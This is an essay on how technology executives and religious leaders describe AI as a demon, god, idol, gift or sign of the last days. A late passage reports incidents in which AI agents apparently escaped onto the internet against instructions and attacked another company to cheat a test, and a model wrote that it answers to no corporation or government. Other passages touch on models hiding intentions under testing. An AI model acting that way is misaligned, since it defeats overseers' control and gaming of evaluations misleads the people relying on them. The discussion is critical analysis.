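Technology executives rarely quote scripture the way a pope or senator does. Few claim biblical authority, and they take their religious images as readily from horror films and popular science as from the Bible. But they decide what their companies build. An executive who describes AI as a demon, a god or a saviour usually also implies something about whether people can control it and whether they could have chosen not to make it.

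### Musk's demon

Elon Musk produced the best-known of these images on 24 October 2014, while taking questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he said, as quoted in HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!*. He compared AI's developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, but it "doesn't work out". Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* reported that Musk also thought AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to humanity. According to Silicon Republic, he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight.

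Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon was a figure of speech, and a genie in a bottle would have served as well. But the comparison still implies that people can choose not to build AI and that nobody can control it once it is built. Anyone who believed both would refuse to build it, which is a much stronger remedy than the oversight Musk asked for.

Musk now owns an AI company and has kept only the concern about control from his earlier statements. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), that AI might still threaten humanity's existence, but that no individual could halt the global race, so he could either watch from outside or take part. He doubted that people could keep final control of machines a million times more intelligent than themselves, and compared future humans to chimpanzees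 in a nature reserve, observed by the machines from a distance. On 1 December, in a *Tablet* magazine interview that Huxiu also translated, he suggested that humanity might be the boot program for digital superintelligence, the small piece of code that starts a computer and then hands over control. He still counted himself on the human team and hoped that the machines would look after people.

Musk is right that no individual can stop the race, but several governments acting together might. He knew this in 2023, when he signed an open letter asking governments to impose a pause on training the largest models if companies would not agree to one.

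He also told Isaacson that stories in which AI wakes up and destroys humanity could do harm, because a superintelligence might absorb them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed a similar worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), writing that models learn from much science fiction about rebellious machines, which could shape their expectations of their own behavior. If they are right, Musk's quotation about the demon is now a small part of the problem, because it has been widely copied online.

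### Altman's sky and angels

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* in November 2023 that ChatGPT and the company's other offerings were not really its products but channels into a single product, "magic intelligence in the sky" (quoted in OODA Loop). The phrase is closer to a joke about cloud computing than to a creed, but it gives OpenAI roughly the position of a priesthood, because the public reaches the intelligence through channels that the company owns and controls.

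Altman sounded more earnest at a developer event in London the next year. According to an engineer who was there, quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman feels like he's "on the side of the angels"*, he said that he prayed to be on God's side, not for God to be on his. That thought, usually credited to Abraham Lincoln, implies that the speaker may be on the wrong side. Altman dropped that possibility in his next sentence, saying that work on the models "definitely feels like being on the side of the angels".

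In October 2026 Altman wrote on X that he was "very uncomfortable" with people who ascribe "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models, and called this "a real safety issue" (Berkowitz 2026, *OpenAI's Altman*). Berkowitz took the post as a dig at Anthropic, which had been consulting religious leaders about its models' morals.

Altman did not explain the danger, but it is easy to infer, and it does not depend on whether the model is conscious. A user who treats a model's answers as revelation stops checking them. Engineers who regard a model as a moral authority may hesitate to retrain it or switch it off. If millions of people defer to the same model, they all repeat its mistakes.

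Jon Barron, a scientist at Google DeepMind, complained the same week about colleagues who "keep trying to elevate the moral standing of checkpoints and harnesses", meaning saved copies of a model and the software around it. He and Altman seem to be allies here, but moral standing is different from authority, since people can believe that a dog's suffering matters without letting the dog make decisions.

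### A church with paperwork

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, meant his religious language literally. According to a commentary from the University of Chicago Divinity School, he filed papers in 2015 for a nonprofit religious corporation, Way of the Future, which drew little notice until *Wired* reported on it two years later. Its stated purpose was to develop "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worshipping it (Solon, 2017). In the *Wired* article *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2017) presented Levandowski as serious about this.

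Levandowski's god has very few divine attributes. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recounts that Levandowski told *Wired* that what people were going to create "will effectively be a god" because it would be a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though it would not make lightning or cause hurricanes. Superior intelligence is a poor reason to worship anything. Christians have traditionally believed that angels know far more than people do, yet near the end of Revelation an angel tells John not to worship him.

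Levandowski went further than Musk has on control. The Hustle's *Anthony Levandowski wants to start a futuristic religion… seriously* quotes him as wanting the machine to see people "as its beloved elders that it respects and takes care of". He told *Wired* he hoped it would say that humans should keep their rights "even though I'm in charge". So he thinks the machine will come and rule, and that people can still affect only how well it treats them.

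The church stayed tiny, and Levandowski closed it around the end of 2020. In November 2023 he announced a new church under the same name and claimed "a couple thousand people", according to Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg interview. This time he described it as a way for someone in rural America to understand AI and help shape how companies build it. That aim is more typical of a civic association than of a congregation.

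Other people in the industry have compared AI with God for reasons unrelated to its power. In a clip that opens Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*, Avi Schiffmann, who sells a wearable AI companion, likens talking to it to talking to God because it is always there and listens "with no judgment". That description does not fit the God of Deuteronomy, who sets curses as well as blessings before his people.

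Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects AI to weaken religion. AP's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* quotes his view that once people create other thinking beings, the idea that "we were made in the image of God" may "go out the window". That would follow only if the image of God meant superior intelligence. Pope Leo XIV, who grounds human dignity in that image, contrasts people with machines by pointing to bodies, love and conscience.

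### Andreessen's saints and Huang's "God AI"

The investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Jones (2023) describes it as 5,200 words in fifteen parts, with line breaks like a poem's. Many sentences begin "We believe", and the headings include "The Enemy" and "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". Andreessen calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" because "We are literally making sand think", a line quoted in Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

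Andreessen's saints are partly a joke. They amount to a reading list, and one of them, John Galt, is the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. But Andreessen is serious about the stakes. He writes that slowing AI causes deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

He also differs from Musk about inevitability. In the manifesto, people control technology, and it will not advance by itself. Andreessen defends accelerationism, which means "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and enemies can stop it. His list of enemies includes "tech ethics" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He says that these are bad ideas and not bad people, which is more generous than Peter Thiel's talk of legionnaires. But this is hard to reconcile with his use of the word "murder", which implies that people are guilty.

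Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading models, uses the word "God" to play AI down. On a podcast in January 2026 he defined "God AI" as a system that understands human language, the genome, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well", according to Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry*. He said he saw no researcher with any reasonable ability to create one. He said it might come someday, but Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* explains that he meant someday on a biblical or galactic scale.

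Huang's definition makes his point easy to defend. A system that was brilliant at breaking into computers but hopeless at protein chemistry would not meet it, yet could still do enormous damage. In the same conversation, he said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with an "end of the world narrative" (Slashdot, *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, citing *Business Insider*). By May he was accusing some fellow chief executives of a "God complex". He argued that apocalyptic warnings can create shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). If students hear that software will soon replace a profession, fewer of them will train for it, even if the person prophesying this means well.

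### Kurzweil and the shape of an apocalypse

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on such hopes. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the **Singularity**, a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, would come in 2045. He argued that progress is exponential because each generation of tools helps build the next. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows about a millionfold in twenty years.

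Kurzweil denies that this takes faith. But the book includes a conversation with Bill Gates about the need for a new religion, and when Gates asks whether it has a God, Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be". He means literally that intelligence will spread through the universe until the universe wakes up. Of these speakers, he is the most certain that the outcome is inevitable, since people have little to decide if progress follows an exponential curve. He also mostly avoids the problem of controlling the machines, because he expects people to merge with them.

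In a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*, and a 2010 book with the same main title, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the popular science of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the age. He found the same elements in both.

| | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Wicked powers oppress the faithful | Minds depend on bodies that forget, age and die |
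| Coming break | God will soon intervene | Machines will soon overtake human intelligence |
| New bodies | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | People copy their minds into computers or robots |
| New world | God makes a new heaven and a new earth | Intelligence fills virtual worlds, then outer space |

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) has the most vivid version of the idea in the third row. He imagines a robot surgeon that copies a conscious patient's brain into a computer, layer by layer, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a new machine. The parallel is Paul telling the Corinthians that the perishable body must put on the imperishable. For his book, Geraci interviewed roboticists and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. Some of the users hoped to live there permanently. He argued that the promise of salvation helps AI research win money and prestige.

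The match is close but imperfect. In Revelation God brings about the break and judges the living and the dead, whereas in Kurzweil's account engineers bring it about and nobody is judged. Paul expects God to transform the body, while Moravec wants to leave it behind, an ambition that early Christian writers attacked in their Gnostic rivals. Geraci's main sources are also popular books, whose authors had a commercial reason to give them grand endings.

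The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that modern technology grew out of Christian hopes. He traced the idea to ninth-century monks, who began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He then followed it through Joachim of Fiore and Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering. His evidence is mostly what inventors wrote about their aims and what they believed in private, but he also cites episodes such as the Apollo 8 crew reading the opening of Genesis aloud from lunar orbit on Christmas Eve 1968. Noble concluded that people who dream of escaping the human condition make poor judges of what ordinary human beings need.

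That conclusion is worth taking seriously, and Huang's complaint about the God complex is a rough version of it. Noble's history is less convincing as an account of causes. He shows that many inventors were devout, but so was nearly everyone in most of the centuries he covers. The American government paid for Apollo mainly to beat the Soviet Union, and would probably have done so even if the astronauts had been atheists.

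The anthropologist Beth Singler studies how people talk about AI online. In a 2020 article she examined Twitter posts with the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", including one from a passenger who had found an empty row on a long flight. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, an idea that a user posted in 2010 on LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. Singler compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of infinite reward or punishment outweighs every ordinary consideration. The passenger was probably joking, but the basilisk frightened some readers, most of whom had no religion. These cases suggest that people can keep religious habits of thought without noticing, and that they may joke about ideas they partly believe.

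### The charge that it is all a religion

Opponents of AI regulation have used this resemblance to attack people they disagree with. In June 2023, four months before he listed his patron saints, Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the movement against AI risk had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", meaning one that expects a sudden and total transformation of the world. In an interview with *The New York Times*, reported by Fortune (2024), Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called his rivals' fascination with artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most tasks, "very religious". He added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in A.G.I." His atheism is not a good reason to doubt AGI, which is a claim about what machines will be able to do.

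Critics of the AI companies also accuse them of religious thinking. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI share a "millenarian pursuit of quasi-divine superintelligence", and that their rivalry recalls the feuds of splinter sects. He attributes this to a change in the industry's purpose, from making tools for other people's ends to treating superintelligence as an end in itself. His evidence includes an essay Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, in which he called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain, told Tech Policy Press that his description of technology as the world's most powerful religion is both literal and metaphorical, which makes the claim very hard to refute.

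Amodei, himself an AI company leader, has objected to religious talk about AI. In October 2024 he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he was put off by public figures who speak of the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and that he thought it dangerous to see practical technical goals in religious terms. In January 2026 he extended this criticism to fear of AI, objecting to "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". His complaint was partly tactical. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and that the backlash polarized the subject.

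Amodei does not always follow his own advice. He took the title *Machines of Loving Grace* from a poem by Richard Brautigan and ended the essay by calling the future it describes "a thing of transcendent beauty". A writer at the blog Continuations took this as a sign that Amodei wants new gods to solve problems the old ones did not. The second essay opens with a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and ends with the hope that humanity will find the strength to prevail "seemingly at the last minute". In the Social Science Research Council's outline of apocalyptic stories, this is the stage when a saviour steps in or, in secular versions, scientists work out just in time how to divert the asteroid.

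But Amodei spends most of his essay sorting the risks into five groups and arguing for limited rules that governments could tighten if the evidence got worse. He says that none of the risks is certain and that the outcome depends on humanity's character, which brings him closer to the covenant of Netanyahu and Hawley than to prophecy. He does call the building of powerful AI inevitable, because of its economic and military value and because there is no way to enforce a halt. Readers can dispute these reasons. A new way to verify a treaty, for example, would weaken the second.

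The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was attacking people for speaking too plainly or saying things that seem weird. He is right that calling a view "quasi-religious" does not answer the argument for it. But Amodei does answer the pessimists elsewhere in his own essay. They argue that training on many tasks will teach a model to seek power, because power helps with nearly every task. His reply, which does not depend on the comparison to religion, is that this assumes a model with a single narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

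### Prophecies and measurements

A forecast can sound like scripture and still be true. William Laurence, the *New York Times* reporter who watched the first atomic test in July 1945, wrote that he felt present at the moment of Creation when the Lord said "Let there be light". Physicists had predicted the explosion from measurements, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the bomb because its makers talked like mystics.

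The resemblance to religion can raise a suspicion about how a group handles evidence. The Baptist preacher William Miller calculated from the book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When March passed, his followers settled on 22 October. When that day passed too, some of them concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. They had left their jobs and churches for this belief, so they had good reason to prefer any reading that preserved it.

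AI companies provide some of the same conditions. In 2013 Altman wrote on his blog that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and that forming a company is the easiest way to do it. In a passage that Gravestein quotes, employees told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had begun "to behave like a spiritual leader". He led colleagues in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and, at a retreat for the company's leaders, burned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human aims. Staff also hold shares whose value depends on AGI arriving, so they may accept a weak argument that it is close.

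Fear can also protect a belief from evidence. If a model behaves badly in a test, a pessimist counts it as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, he can say that it is hiding its intentions. Andreessen had this in mind when he asked what observation would prove the worriers wrong. But researchers can test for hiding by comparing how a model acts when it has signs that it is in a test with how it acts when it has none. If many careful comparisons show no difference, an honest pessimist should worry less. Amodei accepts this standard in a footnote, saying that the search for evidence of danger must be able to turn up evidence of its absence.

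The technologists' main reply is that, unlike Miller, they have data. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document **scaling laws**, the regular improvement of AI systems as developers use more computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text, *L*, falls with the computing power used in training, *C*, roughly as *L* = (*k*/*C*)^0.05, where *k* is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the remaining error by about 11 per cent. Amodei also cites METR, an organization that times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, that length was about four hours.

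These are real measurements that could have come out differently. Kurzweil has at least kept to the dates he gave in 2005, so events can still prove him wrong. In 2024 Amodei made the ability to prove unsolved theorems part of his definition of powerful AI, and AI systems have since proved some.

However, people draw conclusions that go beyond these measurements. The equation describes errors in predicting text. Amodei's view that AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years assumes that the trend will continue, which he admits is not certain, and that success on tasks researchers can time carries over to work they can't time. Predicting the end of disease, or of humanity, also requires predicting what people and institutions will do with such machines, which scaling laws don't cover.

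Optimists also need testable predictions. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder rests on a forecast of how many people AI would save, how soon, and how many it would kill along the way. He asked the people who fear AI for a testable hypothesis, but his manifesto does not contain one for this forecast.

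## Idolatry, stewardship and the end times: churches and other faiths

Clergy who speak of gods and the last days usually mean the words more literally than technology executives do. In the autumn of 2026 Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, preached on the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that Hutchinson, 74, was responding to questions from his congregation of about 150. He told Higgins that in roughly fifty years of preaching he has not heard so much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

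Higgins sees a political risk here for OpenAI and Anthropic. Many Americans already resent AI data centres and the cameras that track cars through their towns, and churches have long turned such resentment into campaigns. He may well be right, but people who believe that AI wants to be God still have to decide whether to oppose a data centre, write to Congress or only pray. Religious leaders' requests depend a good deal on whether they see AI as a rival god, a gift from God, a sign of the last days or a tool whose makers must answer for it. Many of them combine two or three of these views.

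### A rival god

In the Bible, an idol has no will of its own. People make it and worship it, so the charge of idolatry falls on the worshippers. Hutchinson's complaint is different because he describes AI as having a will. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, worries less that AI will become sentient and rebel than that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine".

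If Hutchinson is right, somebody has to contain the machines, whereas if McGrath is right, users have to change their habits, for example by checking a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor before acting on it. Both could be right, and people who revere a system would probably be slow to notice it escaping control.

Bartholomew, the Ecumenical Patriarch of Constantinople, who ranks first in honour among Eastern Orthodox bishops, used the language of idolatry at an economic summit in Istanbul in 2018. Nicolaidis and Costache (2026), in *Contemporary Orthodox Views of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence in Online Resources*, quote him as saying that technology had become an "all-powerful goddess" who demands complete submission. In the same speech he praised technology for treating disease, said that violence, hunger and injustice don't come from a shortage of information, and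 called for technologists, politicians, economists and religious leaders to work together. In May 2025, according to Newsday, he warned an audience in Athens of an "impending robotocracy" and offered faith as the safeguard. He did not ask for a ban in either speech.

Idols also receive sacrifices, and *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, a column in the American Protestant magazine The Christian Century, counts workers and the environment among the sacrifices that AI's promoters ask for. This criticism is close to Leo XIV's phrase about an idolatry of profit, and it is easier to turn into policy than the warning about reverence. If a company lays off its illustrators now on the grounds that AI will make everyone rich later, a legislator can ask when the riches will arrive and whether the illustrators will get any.

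The charge of idolatry carries less weight in religions that honour images. Many Hindus worship a *murti*, an image in which they believe a deity dwells after a priest consecrates it, and they see nothing wrong with its being made by people. A Hindu could object to people revering a chatbot because nobody had consecrated it or because it gave bad advice, but the fact that people made it would not settle the matter. During a festival in the Indian city of Pune in 2017, an engineering company used a robotic arm to wave a lamp before an image of Ganesha. The arm took the worshipper's place, which raised the question of whether an act of worship needs a person to perform it.

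### A gift held in trust

Christians who speak of stewardship believe that God owns the world and that people manage it for him. Vinay Samuel, an Indian theologian who helped found the Oxford Centre for Mission Studies, presented a paper at a webinar held by the Evangelical Fellowship of India on 16 October 2026. According to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026), he said that tool-making had been part of God's design for humanity since creation, but that AI had revived an old human urge "to play God".

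It is hard to say where making tools stops and playing God begins, since people have also called in vitro fertilization and organ transplants playing God. Samuel comes closest to a test when he says that technology is in danger of ruling the people it should serve. By that standard, a warehouse manager may use software to plan shifts but should not let it dismiss a worker without a person hearing the worker's side.

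American evangelicals made the best-known religious case for building AI quickly. On 21 May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent President Trump an open letter, *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosts on its website. Rodriguez leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore served on an evangelical board during Trump's first campaign (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the signatories when the letter was released. They include Doug Clay, who heads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination.

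The signatories believe that God entrusted AI to Trump in particular. In their letter, they call him the world's leader "by Divine Providence" and tell him that the Lord has positioned him "for such a time as this". The phrase comes from the book of Esther, where Mordecai urges his cousin, the queen of Persia, to risk her life by asking the king to spare the Jews. Just before saying it, he warns her that she and her family will perish if she keeps silent. The signatories leave out this warning and use the phrase as a compliment rather than a rebuke.

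The signatories ask Trump to convene an advisory council, or to assign its work to an existing body, and to include people of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern isn't commercial. They also want the country to build AI quickly for medicine and other everyday uses, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Yet they insist that America must win the AI race and that "There is no alternative." These demands conflict if the fastest way to win is to build a machine that nobody can control. The signatories reject winning at all costs, which suggests that control matters more to them than winning, but they don't say what evidence of control a company should have to produce.

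The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and it organized the 2023 pause letter that Elon Musk signed. Two years later its representatives sent journalists a letter whose signatories "do not want to see the AI revolution slowing". The alliance between the institute and the signatories makes sense if both care most about uncontrollable machines, but they still disagree about the speed of AI development.

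An Orthodox official started from the same belief, that human beings belong to God, but proposed a much harsher policy. In 2019 Georgios Lekkas, who worked in the Church of Greece's office to the European Union, responded to the EU's draft ethical guidelines on AI. He wanted governments to treat research into merging human and machine abilities as a crime against humanity, and to legislate against AI systems that people could mistake for human beings. He also cited the forbidden Tree of Knowledge in Genesis as a warning against unrestrained development. Nicolaidis and Costache object that his demands are hard to reconcile with the 2016 Orthodox council in Crete, where the bishops called scientific research "a gift from God to humanity". Read literally, the research ban would also cover work on medical brain implants.

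Moore and Rodriguez could defend speed with the parable of the talents in Matthew 25, in which a master condemns the servant who buried his money instead of putting it to work. Lekkas could answer with Genesis 2:15, in which God puts Adam in the garden to work it and take care of it. If people are stewards of AI, both sides must answer for it to God, its true owner, so neither can accept a company's claim that its invention is nobody else's business. To choose between them, a believer needs to know how likely a particular system is to escape control and whether anyone could repair the damage, which the Bible doesn't say.

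### Signs of the last days

Hutchinson told Higgins that as more people predict doom, others conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". The conclusion doesn't follow. Researchers who expect AI agents to escape control base their forecasts on tests and incidents, so the quality of those forecasts doesn't depend on Revelation. None of them expects a beast to require a mark on the hand or forehead, so if they turned out to be right about runaway agents, that would confirm very little of Revelation 13.

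Patriarch Kirill, who leads the Russian Orthodox Church, told Russian state television in January 2019 that the data companies collect about people's locations, interests and fears would allow outsiders to control those people. The Moscow Times (2019) quotes him as saying that "control from a single point" heralds the Antichrist, who will be a person at the head of the worldwide web. His warning resembles Peter Thiel's argument and implies that nobody should have so much power.

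Kirill returned to the subject on 26 November 2026 at the World Russian People's Council, the body that had called Russia the katechon two years earlier. He told delegates that AI had made the fulfilment of the prophecies of the Apocalypse seem closer than ever, the Ukrainian site InternetUA reports. He called AI a force more powerful than nuclear weapons and said that God would give Christians the mission of taming it. According to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, he argued that humans can be stronger than AI only in will and morality, that unrestrained consumption destroys both, and that only faith in God preserves them. Meduza's *Russian Orthodox Patriarch Kirill says God will task Christians with taming AI* (2026) adds that he gave Russia a special role because of its "advanced technology and deep faith".

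Kirill has a point about will, because governments sometimes know the cautious course and lack the resolve to stick to it. But resolve is not enough, because a devout engineer needs the same instruments as an atheist one to detect deception in a model. His earlier warning also applies to his new proposal, since a Russian state that had tamed AI would be a single point of control. Like Moore and Rodriguez, he has concluded that God chose his own country for the task. If both governments believed their clergy, each would have a religious reason to refuse limits that applied to both.

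The Russian priest Pavel Ostrovsky takes a more modest position. According to an October 2026 report by the news site ABN 24, he said that AI cannot itself be the Antichrist, but that a person could use it for total control over humanity. This agrees with the older Christian view of the Antichrist as a person, and it puts the focus on whoever owns the technology. A believer who shares this position could support limits on state surveillance without deciding whether the last days have begun.

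Nicolaidis and Costache, who surveyed Orthodox material published online before 2024, found most apocalyptic claims in independent articles. One anonymous writer described a priest's conversation with ChatGPT and then abruptly announced that AI could be the Beast of the Apocalypse. Nicolaidis and Costache found church documents mostly balanced and blame the independent writers for spreading panic. Their survey covered only material in English, Greek and Romanian. In 2026 Kirill, who heads the largest Orthodox church, used apocalyptic language from an official platform, so the divide between bishops and independent writers is less firm than the survey suggests. Another senior bishop, Patriarch Ilia II of Georgia, warned that AI could drive the world into an abyss of sins "previously unseen", according to SPZH's *Georgian Patriarch*. His warning was moral rather than prophetic.

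Belief in the last days can also make people calmer about AI. In June 2023 delegates of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They resolved to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection", and declared that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can take his power from him.

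Joseph Mattera, an American church leader, develops this hope in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026). He argues that people are stewards of creation but not sovereign over it, so no company, government or scientist has the authority to decide whether the human race continues. He cites Babel, where God stepped in when a united humanity went too far, and Matthew 24:22, where Jesus says that God will cut short the days of disaster so that some people survive. Mattera writes that Revelation ends with Christ's victory, not with machines ruling over the ruins.

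Mattera's first argument has stronger consequences than he may intend. Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reports that in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above ten per cent. If nobody has the authority to decide whether humanity continues, nobody has the authority to run such a risk on humanity's behalf, and Mattera has given Christians a reason to demand a halt. His second argument makes a halt somewhat less urgent, because it implies that AI cannot kill everyone. But he accepts that people can cause enormous devastation short of extinction. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population or more, and it was compatible with what he believes about how history ends. A Christian who shares his hope therefore has almost as much reason as anyone else to guard against an AI catastrophe.

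Several British Christians whom Evangelicals Now interviewed doubted the forecasts on other grounds. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought that human extinction "seems overblown" but expected AI agents to be able to do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Gavin Merrifield, the general secretary of Christians in Science, suspected that AI companies were calling for caution because their investments looked shaky. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that depends on a materialist worldview. He is right that nobody has proved it inevitable, but the dangers Wyatt described require only machines that are good at certain tasks, whether or not minds are purely material.

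Other religions also teach that the world is in decline, but their institutions say little about this when they discuss AI. Many Hindus believe we live in the Kali Yuga, the last and worst of four ages, after which the cycle begins again, but Narendra Modi did not mention it at the Delhi summit. Muslims expect a deceiver called the Dajjal before the last day, and some popular preachers connect him with modern technology. Scholars of Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organization, raised a more practical concern in a 2023 ruling on AI, telling Muslims not to rely on a chatbot's answers as religious rulings because nobody can guarantee that they are correct.

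### A tool whose makers must answer

In the same 2023 resolution, the Southern Baptists wrote that human beings "alone, as distinct moral agents created by God", bear moral responsibility for developing and using AI. They called on leaders in government and industry to develop, maintain and regulate it with the utmost care, and on everyone who uses it not to deceive others or exploit them for gain or power. They also based human worth on the image of God rather than on ability, so their view of human dignity would hold even if machines outperformed people at everything.

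The Baptist Paper's *SBC messengers adopt historic resolution on the ethics of AI* calls this resolution the first definitive statement on AI ethics by a national denomination. It followed a 2019 statement by evangelical leaders that the Southern Baptists' ethics commission organized. More than 70 people signed that statement, according to the commission. Richard Land, who led the commission for 25 years, explains in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions show the denomination's consensus at a particular time and do not bind anyone's conscience.

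By that measure, AI had become a lower priority by 2026. A committee prepared the eleven texts in *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) for the June meeting in Orlando two weeks after Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*, and none of them is about AI. The closest deals with worship in a digital age. Its drafters allow churches to use digital tools but insist that believers must gather in person and that nobody can receive baptism or the Lord's Supper online. The denomination's churches can apply this rule, unlike an appeal for the utmost care.

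In Christian Daily International's *As AI emerges we should not be surprised* (2026), Vijayesh Lal, general secretary of the Evangelical Fellowship of India, discusses two incidents involving OpenAI systems. In July 2026, he writes, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the open internet against instructions and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat a test. He also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote a note telling its future self that it did not answer to corporations or governments. Lal argues that people have made AI in their own image, so its faults are largely theirs. He concludes that people cannot outsource conscience, judgement or accountability before God.

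Engineers can explain the cheating more plainly. Developers train models to get high scores, and the models learn to get them by any available means. Both explanations trace the fault to people, but a company can change how it scores its models, while it cannot remove original sin. If it accepted only Lal's account, it might treat such incidents as unavoidable, which is the opposite of what he wants.

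Samuel also compared AI systems that break their designers' rules with humanity's disobedience in Genesis. The comparison is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI cannot be conscious as humans are. Adam and Eve are guilty because they understood the command and broke it. If an AI system understands nothing in that sense, the guilt must lie with whoever built and released it, as Lal says.

#### The golem

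Jewish writers have a story that suits this view unusually well. In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him. When the man doesn't answer, Zeira recognizes him as the work of his colleagues and tells him to return to dust. Later storytellers called such a creature a golem and said its maker could stop it by erasing a letter from the word on its forehead, which changed the Hebrew for "truth" to "dead". In one version the golem grows so large that it collapses on its maker and crushes him.

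In 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke at the dedication of a computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Its builders had named it Golem at his suggestion. He compared it with the golem of Prague legend and ended, half joking, by telling both the machine and its creator not to destroy the world. The golem is a powerful servant, not a god or a sign of the end of history, and the stories about it concern its maker's skill, foresight and ability to switch it off.

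Rabbis have also used the story to settle questions of law. Around 1700 Zvi Ashkenazi ruled that a golem could not count towards the ten men required for Jewish public prayer, partly because Zeira had destroyed one and nobody accused him of murder. A modern reader could apply the same reasoning to shutting down an AI model, but would need a better reason than Zeira's for thinking that the model is not a person. Zeira identified the golem by its silence, and a chatbot would have answered him fluently.

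The Qur'an contains a similar idea about responsibility. In 33:72, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse to bear it, and humanity accepts it. Muslim thinkers often connect this trust with moral responsibility. On that reading, a person who lets a machine decide is still responsible for the decision, because only human beings accepted the trust.

#### What the institutions ask for

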